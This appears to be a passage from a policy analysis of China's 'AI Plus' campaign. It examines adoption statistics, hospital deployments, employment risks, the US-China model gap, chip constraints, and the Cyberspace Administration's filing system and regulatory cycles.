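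Jiang et al (2025) later examined what China's top 100 hospitals had published about their DeepSeek models. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, they counted 58 deployments, mostly to support clinical decisions:

- For 21 of them (36 percent), the hospital clearly stated that it had assessed the model before using it.
- For 13 (22 percent), it gave the results of an assessment.
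- For 5 (9 percent), it identified possible risks and ways to deal with them.

Some of the other hospitals may have tested their models without publishing anything, so the true share could be higher than 36 percent. But these are leading hospitals, with more specialists and money for testing than a county hospital has. They also tended to report better performance and fewer risks than the research literature did, as would be expected if their announcements were intended for publicity.

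There is less evidence about harm to patients. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal study that followed public concerns up to June 2025, reported no known liability disputes over DeepSeek in hospitals. This is only mildly reassuring, because disputes take time to reach court and patients may not know that a model influenced their treatment.

Some uses carry less risk and could save a lot of work. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical informatics journal, reports a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-ups. For example, a nurse who used to contact 10 patients a day could contact 400 with an automated system. Whether this improves patients' health depends on how the hospital responds when they report serious symptoms.

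Patients use AI too, sometimes to good effect. One doctor said in the same news report that he was angry when a patient used DeepSeek to question the treatment, until he checked the medical guidelines and found that they had changed. The patient had used an ordinary chatbot rather than the hospital's own installation.

### Adoption on paper

A firm can report AI adoption without using AI much. If a company buys chatbot accounts for its 500 employees and only 20 use them every week, it still counts as an adopter in a survey of firms, just like a competitor where all 500 do. An official who needs more adopters therefore has little incentive to get the other 480 employees to use the chatbot.

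Local plans can also encourage activity that comes before adoption and may never lead to it. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) calls for every larger industrial firm in the province to have an "AI + Manufacturing" diagnostic by 2027. A diagnostic could show a factory owner where AI would pay off, but the province could reach its target even if most owners then bought nothing. Its goal for finished agents is much smaller, at around 100.

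A loose definition of AI raises the numbers further. To illustrate the NDRC's 80 percent figure, Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* describes a dental company in Guizhou that now makes prostheses within a day instead of a week. The newspaper attributes this to digital manufacturing, including "intelligent 3D printing". The faster production helps patients, but 3D printing does not require AI.

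Academic studies of companies often have the same problem. In *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) measured AI adoption at Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2023 partly by counting how often 72 AI-related terms, including "big data analytics" and "distributed computing", appeared in their annual reports. The score is the natural logarithm of one plus the count, so a company that goes from 9 mentions to 99 doubles its score from 2.3 to 4.6, even if it uses no more AI than before.

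By 2020 and 2021, about half of the companies in the study showed some AI activity on these measures. Six years later, MIIT put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent. The study covered listed companies, which are usually bigger, and a company can mention AI without using it, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that adoption fell.

Rech and colleagues warn that government pressure can lead to "symbolic or compliance-driven uptake", including the rebranding of existing work as AI. They mention this as a known problem with the data and did not test how common it is. Their AI measures helped predict which companies would get into financial trouble two years later, so the disclosures contain some information. This link may exist because healthy companies have more money for AI, or more time to write about it.

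Patent counts may also be misleading. Rech and colleagues link an increase in AI patents around 2019 and 2020 to the incentives that followed the 2017 plan, when provinces subsidized patents. In 2018, engineers had a reason to describe an invention as AI even if they would have called it "automation" in 2016.

One way to detect empty adoption would be to measure how many companies keep an AI service after its subsidy ends. If a city pays half the cost for a year, the share of companies that then renew at full price would show how many find the service useful. Companies that only wanted to please the city or try something cheap would probably cancel.

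### What would have happened without AI Plus

Neither the official adoption rates nor the studies of hospitals and listed companies show how much AI Plus contributed. The research centre's figures suggest a rough upper limit for manufacturing. They put AI adoption in key tasks at 34.2 percent in early 2026, up 5.5 points from the year before. That implies a rate of 28.7 percent a year earlier, when Document No. 11 had had little or no time to take effect. The document probably accounts for at most 5.5 points, since adoption was unlikely to have fallen without it while models were improving.

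The campaign probably explains much less, because AI was also getting cheaper and better. Suppose an agent would save a factory 300,000 yuan a year, and the factory will buy it once it costs less than that per year. The yearly cost falls from 500,000 yuan in 2025 to 400,000 in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. Without help, the factory buys the agent in 2027. A voucher for 30 percent of the cost cuts the 2026 price to 280,000 yuan, so the factory buys it a year earlier.

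The voucher's effect lasts only a year, and there is no effect if the factory lacks the data or reliability that an agent needs. A subsidy helps most when the price is only slightly too high.

Competition between companies has also spread AI to households. Chinese internet companies spent so much on giveaways to win AI users that in February 2026 the market regulator, worried about a price war, demanded that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others rein in their promotions, according to The Wire China. Here private companies were pushing adoption and the state restrained them, although giveaways would not sustain adoption for long if they bankrupted the companies offering them.

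The ministries issued their plans for energy, manufacturing and education months apart, so researchers could check whether AI use in each field rose soon after its plan. They would need monthly data on AI use, measured the same way in every field, and "over 30 percent" is far too vague. They would also have to allow for companies that acted early because they expected a plan.

AI Plus has most likely sped up deployment somewhat where a lack of money or official permission was holding it back. It has clearly increased the number of projects that officials report. The adoption figures don't demonstrate a large national effect, though one is possible.

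### If the campaign succeeds too well

Wide deployment could also create problems that later slow it down. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes two ways AI Plus could go wrong. It could fail because money runs out, cities waste their resources or the technology hits unexpected bottlenecks. Or it could succeed so quickly that even an adaptive authoritarian state cannot manage the social disruption. Singer considers the second more challenging.

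He is especially worried about graduates. Young Chinese compete in the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, for places that should lead to good jobs. But a student who starts a degree at 18 may find at 22 that AI has transformed the field. The government is also encouraging more students to go to graduate school, so some will not look for work until 25, when their choice of subject will be even more out of date. If jobs disappear for graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees, the leadership will face a new source of unrest.

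Singer admits that AI could create office jobs that nobody can imagine yet, and that China is already planning to change which subjects its universities offer. His suggestion that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a matching increase in disruption is too simple. A robot that replaces workers in a dangerous mine and a program that replaces junior accountants might add the same amount to the economy, but they would affect graduates very differently.

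Few manufacturers use large models, which also suggests that factories are still far from the transformation he describes. But young people could feel the effects much earlier, because a company can stop hiring juniors once AI does part of their work, without dismissing anyone and long before it reorganises the rest of the business. If unemployment rose, the leadership might restrict AI in some jobs, and the campaign would end up slowing deployment.

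Officials have begun to take the risk to jobs more seriously, at least in public. In January 2026, MIIT vice minister Zhang Yunming said that restructuring did not mean jobs would disappear, and that major technologies had created new jobs in the past (China Daily, 2026). By 31 July, an NDRC spokesman had promised to respond to AI's effects on employment and income distribution, according to UDN's *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長*.

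In November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng went further, promising closer monitoring and early warning of job losses from AI and a social safety net adapted to new kinds of work, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*. He did not say what level of unemployment would prompt the government to act. A warning system helps only if officials are willing to slow a project down or pay the people who lose their jobs because of it.

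The NDRC plans to use AI first in dangerous jobs, such as mining, that few graduates want. But at the same press conference, Wang praised AI agents that review contracts, prepare customs declarations and assess insurance claims, the kind of work many graduates start with.

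## Whether wide deployment also speeds up the best models

The AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI, but it could also improve China's best models if their developers earn or learn enough from users. Chinese leaders expect this. In Document No. 11, the State Council wrote that demand for new applications should lead to scientific and technological breakthroughs, and at its meeting on 16 October 2026 it called for applications to drive innovation. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT advisory committee, told National Business Daily that China should not fixate on competing over model size. He wants developers to collect data and refine their technology in real workplaces.

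Wide use could also slow the development of the best models, because chips used to answer customers' questions cannot be used to train a new model at the same time.

### Adoption or AGI?

Observers disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American ones. They compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because of government policy. But the state also supports research. In *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues list research, talent and subsidised computing, as well as applications, as the main ways state support will likely speed up Chinese AI.

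Sheehan expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise money, chips, talent and officials' energy for AI. Because the plan directs these scarce resources towards applications, he thinks applications are probably the Party's top priority. He cites the analyst Julian Gewirtz, who asks whether the public focus on applications could be meant to hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan says nobody can rule this out, but he offers no evidence for such a programme. The plan would leave out AGI whether the leaders were hiding the goal or did not have it, so its text cannot settle the question.

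Johnson argued in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation that the Chinese government treats deployment and frontier research as inseparable. His best evidence comes from outside AI Plus. In 2020, two ministries and the Beijing city government backed a new institute for research on agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023, the city promised to pool computing power, pay for research on large-model algorithms and explore new paths to AGI.

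Some of his other evidence is weaker. He says that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but its targets are for devices and agents, and it never uses the term AGI. He also cites "general AI" competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, which are officially named as contests for applications. The Chinese term can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, so an official who uses it may only mean a chatbot that can do many things.

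AI Plus also supports AI development, which people can miss if they see it purely as an adoption plan. Gong Ke, who runs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a panel in Davos in January 2026 that the document does not mention AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He was right about AGI but wrong about chips. In item 9, the State Council supports "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and wants faster progress on very large computing clusters. In item 7, it asks for research on basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient training. Frontier laboratories need this work, but a hospital can adopt a chatbot without it. The plan sets targets and deadlines for adoption but none for these items.

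Local spending also favours applications. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source and five times as much for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* in American Affairs. But local governments also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computers for training. The article concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the idea that China is secretly racing to AGI or is indifferent to it.

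### What developers gain from their users

If use improves models, AI Plus could speed up frontier AI even if nobody in Beijing cares about AGI. The simplest way is through revenue, which developers can spend on training their next models. But Chinese developers charge little. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked several models to build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. At these prices, Moonshot would need about four such jobs, and Alibaba about twelve, to take in as much as Anthropic does from one.

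Many users run an open model on their own servers, so they pay the developer nothing unless they buy something else from it, such as technical support. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The effect also depends on who a developer's customers are. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Zhipu gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing models on the premises of businesses and other organisations. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. AI Plus could bring Zhipu many new customers but would help MiniMax much less.

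Data is the second possible gain. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said at the Davos panel that China's huge manufacturing and retail industries offer developers data and uses to try out. But developers don't automatically receive this data. If a hospital runs DeepSeek's model on its own server, the doctors' questions and corrections stay there unless the hospital shares them. Installations on customers' premises may therefore bring Zhipu most of its money but very little data.

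Much of the data from deployment would not help a frontier model. Photographs of scratched steel improve a system that detects scratches but do not make a language model better at mathematics. Records of AI agents at work could be more useful. If an agent fills in a customs form incorrectly and an employee fixes it, the developer can train the next version on the correction, and such examples are probably hard to find on the internet.

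Developers also gain experience from wide deployment. A company with millions of users has to find cheaper ways to run its models, and some of these also help with training. One is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan writes in the Brookings article that Alibaba can halve memory use this way without losing performance, and that Moonshot has built quantization into training.

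AI Plus probably did little to make Moonshot efficient. Zhang said the company knew from the start that it could not simply buy more computing power, so it would have had to become efficient even without a national campaign. She also claimed that Moonshot builds comparable models with 1 percent of the resources of other frontier laboratories, but she did not explain how the company calculated that figure.

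### What facial recognition shows

The best evidence that serving the state can help a Chinese AI company comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that works for the police can gain access to huge amounts of video from street cameras. The economists asked whether this data also helped the company make products for private customers.

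They could not simply compare companies with and without police contracts, because better companies may win more of them. Instead, they compared companies whose first contracts probably gave them different amounts of data. They called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Their basic equation is:

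y(i,t) = Σ β₁(T) × T(i,t) × Data(i) + Σ β₂(T) × T(i,t) + α(t) + γ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the number of commercial software products that company i has released by half-year t. T(i,t) counts the half-years before or after the company's first contract, and Data(i) is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if not. α(t) accounts for changes over time that affect all the companies, γ(i) accounts for permanent differences between them, and ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. The important number is β₁, the additional output associated with a data-rich contract.

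After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2 percent increase over their level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, a 51.9 percent increase. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference.

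Companies with data-scarce contracts also added about 5.8 commercial products over the same three years. Only about a quarter of the increase at companies with data-rich contracts, 1.9 of 7.7 products, is linked to the richer data. The rest came with having any contract or would have happened anyway.

Yang told Harvard Magazine (*Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022) that government work may not have taken engineers away from commercial products, because companies can use the same algorithm for both. For example, a program that finds a suspect in a crowd can also count customers in a shop.

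As with the research on government funds, the number of products is a weak measure of their quality, although the result also held when the economists counted only major releases. They caution in a summary for VoxChina that gains at individual companies do not necessarily mean more innovation overall. If a company with police data takes customers from a rival, the rival may develop fewer products.

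### Does the result apply to language models?

The result probably applies less to large language models. Police video was valuable because companies could hardly get anything like it elsewhere. Language models learn largely from text and code, which developers can mostly collect without a government contract, so a city's planning documents would add little.

The economists' theory suggests another difference. They distinguish between inputs a company can use for several purposes at once, such as data and algorithms, and inputs it can use for only one at a time, such as engineers and machines. Government work helps commercial products when the shared inputs matter more. For large language models, the scarcest input is chips, which a company can use for only one job at a time.

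Agents and robots are closer to the case in the study. Developers cannot download records of thousands of warehouse robots dropping boxes, just as facial-recognition companies could not download police video. If AI Plus puts many robots to work and their makers can collect the data, deployment could speed up development of the best robots while doing little for the best language models.

### When users and researchers need the same chips

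Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40 percent to serve users and 60 percent to train new models. A successful adoption campaign brings more users, and the share of chips serving them rises to 60 percent. That leaves 40,000 chips for training instead of 60,000, a third fewer. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, a run that used to take 90 days now takes 135.

The developer has several ways to avoid the delay. It could get another 20,000 chips to serve the new users and still train on 60,000. It could find a way to answer each question with a third less computing, so that 40,000 chips are enough for the larger number of users. It could also run some of its training at night, when fewer people use its service. But if cheaper answers attract still more users, the developer will need some of the saved chips to serve them.

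More users also bring more revenue, but revenue speeds up training only if the developer can buy or rent more chips. Chinese developers often cannot, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict the supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after the US government tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. When a laboratory cannot get more chips, serving more users can easily leave fewer for training.

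The conflict is smaller if the company uses different chips for training and for serving users. Suppose it trains on 60,000 Nvidia chips and serves users on 40,000 from Huawei. If Huawei can supply another 20,000, the company can serve the additional users without taking chips away from training. But this works only if Chinese chipmakers can increase production as fast as demand grows.

Customers who run models themselves do not use the developer's chips, but they may compete with the developer for new ones. This competition matters little if they buy chips that no laboratory would choose for training.

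### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Some analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models in time, by how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. Epoch AI, an American research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests. Others give the difference in scores as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reports such a figure from Stanford's AI Index, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives one from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state newspaper China Daily published another in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

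| Estimated gap | What it compares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Best models on Epoch's index | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| 6 to 7 months | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI |
| 2 to 3 months | Frontier models | Spring 2026 | Graylin |
| 2.7% | Best models in Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Business Today |
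| 6%, down from 9% in May | Bloomberg Intelligence's measure | June 2026 | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| About 3% | Top models | October 2026 | China Daily |

The percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. The 2.7 percent comes from scores on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the best American model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one at 1,464. If these points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without any change in the models.

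Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 107 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model and four months behind the May model. If American scores rose steadily between January and May, the gap is about five months.

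Epoch AI also found, in May 2026, that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Because most leading Chinese models are open, this gap is easy to mistake for the one between China and the United States.

The gap also varies by task. El Financiero described Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model, but Heffernan mentions a joint US-UK assessment that found it significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

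The most recent evidence suggests the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. Tom's Hardware reports that it may reach nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on another index, from Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, but a little of that difference comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method.

### Why the gap does not measure the policy

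The gap depends on how fast developers in both countries progress. If Chinese and American developers both start improving their models twice as fast, Chinese models can stay seven months behind. If American developers slow down, the gap can shrink even if Chinese developers don't speed up.

Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American models. They train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, and can copy techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, China is about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If that is right, following American work has cut the US lead by about half, independently of AI Plus.

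Heffernan cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimated that, without distillation, a computing advantage of about 16 to 1 would put the United States 13 months ahead, about twice its actual lead. But the two estimates may not be independent, because ChinaTalk draws on the institute's work. Both also describe a situation that nobody has observed.

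Other policies changed at the same time as AI Plus. Suppose the campaign helped Chinese developers finish their models one month earlier, but losing access to rented chips in other Asian countries delayed them by three months. The gap would grow by two months, and AI Plus would look harmful even though it helped. Better protection against distillation could hide the campaign's benefit in the same way. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with American developers' efforts to hide how their models reason.

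If AI Plus had greatly accelerated frontier models and nothing else had changed, the gap should have become much smaller after August 2025. Epoch's average since 2023 is seven months, and the estimates for late 2026 are still six to seven, so either AI Plus had only a small effect on frontier models or something else offset it.

### Developers with their own ambitions

Several Chinese developers would probably try to build AGI under almost any policy. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. According to American Affairs, the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have also said their mission is to reach AGI by making language models larger.

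In September 2025, a month after Document No. 11, Alibaba's Wu said that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Johnson treats this as a sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But Alibaba has a commercial reason to tell customers that AI will become much more powerful, because it sells cloud computing. The State Council had mentioned neither goal, so Wu was at least going beyond its plan.

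Graylin thinks outsiders exaggerate how much the state directs these companies. They mainly compete with each other to survive, and he says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. The companies had commercial reasons for releasing even the open models that suit official policy well. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted other developers to build on its models.

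An ambitious company still needs money for chips, however. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money, which could speed up a laboratory's work on AGI even if the laboratory chose that goal itself. This would be an effect of direct funding and would not show that wide deployment improves the best models.

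Comparing developers could test the effect of deployment more directly. If customers won through AI Plus help a company build better models, Zhipu should have improved faster than MiniMax since August 2025, because it depends much more on organisations that install its models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in June 2026, but one model is weak evidence, and Zhipu may have had better engineers or more chips. Its later delays suggest that even a company with many domestic customers cannot improve its models quickly when it runs short of chips.

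## When Beijing tightens its AI rules and when it loosens them

China's binding AI rules mostly apply when a company offers a product to the public. Regulators can delay a chatbot's launch or take it off the market, but no rule limits how capable a model may become. The government has tightened and loosened its control several times since 2017, and the pattern gives some clues about when it might slow AI down.

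### How a service passes the filing system

A company must file a generative AI service if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers public chatbots. The system grew out of an online registry that the CAC set up for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts and videos a user sees. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes what developers have to submit, and the Carnegie Endowment describes how officials check it. The process has four main steps:

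1. The developer applies through the local office of the CAC.
2. It explains how it trained the system, including which datasets it used, and assesses the security of its own product.
3. CAC teams audit the service, mainly to see how often it gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.
4. The CAC publishes the filing, and the company shows the model's name and filing number in its app.

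The self-assessment depends on the developer's honesty. Officials can check political answers more easily, because they can type in the questions themselves.

Companies that build on an already approved model face a simpler process. If a travel agency connects its booking app to such a model, it only has to register the app with the local office. One approved model can therefore support hundreds of products, which suits a government that wants AI to spread quickly.

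By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had passed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table adds earlier totals from the Carnegie Endowment and two reports in the business newspaper Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| End of | Services filed | Apps registered locally | Source |
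|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | Not given | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2024 | 302 | Not given | Carnegie Endowment |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

About 20 services a month passed review in 2024, and about 67 a month in September and October 2026. Singer and Sheehan, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment history, think the increase from 2023 to 2024 shows that officials had grown confident they could control what chatbots say. They also suggest that officials worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a post can reach millions.

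In its announcement, the CAC did not disclose how many companies applied, how many failed or how long they waited. The number of approvals alone cannot show the waiting time, which also depends on the length of the queue. If 67 services pass each month, a new applicant will wait about two months when 134 services are already waiting and about six months when 402 are.

### What filing leaves alone

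A laboratory that trains a model for its own research does not have to file, because it does not offer a public service. The same is true of a bank whose staff use a model internally, and of most of the industrial uses that AI Plus promotes. Filing therefore neither slows most of these uses nor makes them safer.

Filing also comes after training. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and gets approval in April. The public waits three months, but the researchers can start on the next model in January. If the service would have earned 20 million yuan a month, though, the delay leaves the developer with 60 million yuan less to spend on chips. Filing can therefore slow frontier development indirectly, especially at a young company that depends on sales.

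The rules do affect training in one direct way, because having to disclose their datasets gives developers a reason to leave out material that officials might object to. Leaving out banned political books may weaken a model's knowledge of history, but should make little difference to its mathematics or programming.

### Companions and robots

The newest filing category covers human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots that talk to users as a friend or partner would. National rules for these services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like agents that users had customised, a clear case of regulation reducing what people could use.

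Only one of the 133 services that passed filing in September and October was a human-like service. This may be because few companies applied so soon after the rules took effect, or because the checks were strict. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) lists three approved phone services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun.

On 2 December 2026 MIIT proposed similar limits for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the planned standard would bar robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on and let users turn off the emotional mode with one touch. The standard would be mandatory, but MIIT was still asking for comments on whether to develop it. Chinese companies expected to build more than 100,000 humanoid robots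 that year, so many will be in use before any such standard applies.

These limits would hardly affect the industrial robots that AI Plus promotes, because a warehouse robot needs no emotional mode. They would matter much more to a company that sells companionship to lonely people, because it relies on customers' dependence to keep them paying.

### The national AI law

China had no national AI law by early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Officials had repeatedly promised that year to speed up work on one: the justice minister at the annual session of the legislature, the State Council in its May legislative plan, and the NDRC on 31 July (Tang, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, 2026) and again on 3 November.

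The legislature sounded less urgent. Its plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), calls for the relevant bodies to research and draft the law but sets no date for lawmakers to consider it.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slow approach in the same interview. He told Legal Daily that China makes rules for specific problems first and can write a unified law once it understands the technology and its uses better. A general law written too early might contain only vague principles. He wants the law to put innovation first and tolerate failed experiments, but he would also move filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-level law, which would make them harder to ignore.

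The NDRC also plans to tighten some rules and loosen others. On 3 November its official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to use, and said companies should disclose risks, accidents and security flaws. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. If the standards cover development, they will apply to laboratory work that the filing rules don't cover. Wang gave no thresholds or tests, so it is too early to know whether the standards would delay anyone.

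### The four-period theory

In their July 2025 history for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control over AI when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. A weak economy also pushes it towards loosening, because leaders need growth. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
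|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Much investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict control of technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Milder rules |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

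### The crackdown

The crackdown began with finance in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed its shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. The government also destroyed much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

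The CAC wrote its first two major sets of AI rules in these years. The first, on recommendation algorithms, gave users the right to switch recommendations off, and platforms added the option. Other parts of that set were too vague to enforce, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy." The second set required companies to label deepfakes and check the real names of people who make them. The CAC completed it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

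Political control was the main reason for the recommendation rules, but Sheehan traces some clauses to journalists and academics who had described how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous working conditions. The rules therefore protect workers scheduled by algorithms, and they also ban excessive price discrimination.

It is hard to tell whether the crackdown slowed AI research. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition at the time, which helped persuade leaders that China could regulate strictly without falling behind. ChatGPT then showed that China was behind in language models. But it also surprised companies in countries that had seen no crackdown, so China might not have built it first even without one.

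### How the 2023 draft became milder

The CAC first responded to ChatGPT with another strict set of rules, the draft measures for generative AI that it published on 11 April 2023. The draft covered almost the same subjects as the CAC's deepfake rules, with more emphasis on text and training data. It would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and model output was true and accurate.

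The standard was impossible to meet because a language model learns from huge amounts of text, including novels, jokes and mistakes, and sometimes hallucinates. If a chatbot answered 10 million questions a day and made a false statement in one of every 1,000 answers, its developer would break the rule 10,000 times a day.

China's leaders also needed new industries at the time and could not risk losing AI. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, the property market was in crisis, and protests against the Covid lockdowns had shaken the leadership a few months earlier. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and it was not yet clear that the immediate effect would be modest.

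Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Technology companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had the most obvious interest, because it had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie chatbot a month before the draft and needed rules that would let it open the service to everyone.

The final measures of July 2023 included many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC, the ministry responsible for growth, signed them second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is one sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so this suggests that the NDRC now had more say. A standards committee linked to the CAC then drafted detailed security requirements, which were burdensome but made developers' obligations clearer. The government also postponed its plans for a national AI law.

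Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles. Officials could use the phrase to defend looser rules on security grounds, without arguing that security should be taken less seriously.

This episode supports the four-period theory but also complicates it. The CAC wrote the strict draft five months after ChatGPT's release, when leaders already felt that China was behind. Their sense of weakness helped critics get the draft softened, but it didn't stop the regulator from proposing strict rules in the first place. Regulators in many countries also soften drafts after hearing objections, so some of the change might have happened even when leaders felt confident. Comparing how much the CAC changed its earlier drafts on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes would help separate the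 effect of leaders' sense of weakness from that of ordinary consultation.

### Confidence or growth?

In two periods, Beijing's AI policy followed its confidence in the technology more closely than it followed economic growth. In the first period, the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year, but leaders thought China was behind in AI and kept regulation light. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3 percent. These figures come from Singer and Sheehan, and they do not quite fit their claim that technological confidence and economic strength moved together until 2025.

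The years after DeepSeek released R1 are therefore a useful test. Beijing should have tightened its rules in that period if confidence matters most, and kept them loose if growth does. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control but thought the weak economy might limit it, and they did not commit to either prediction.

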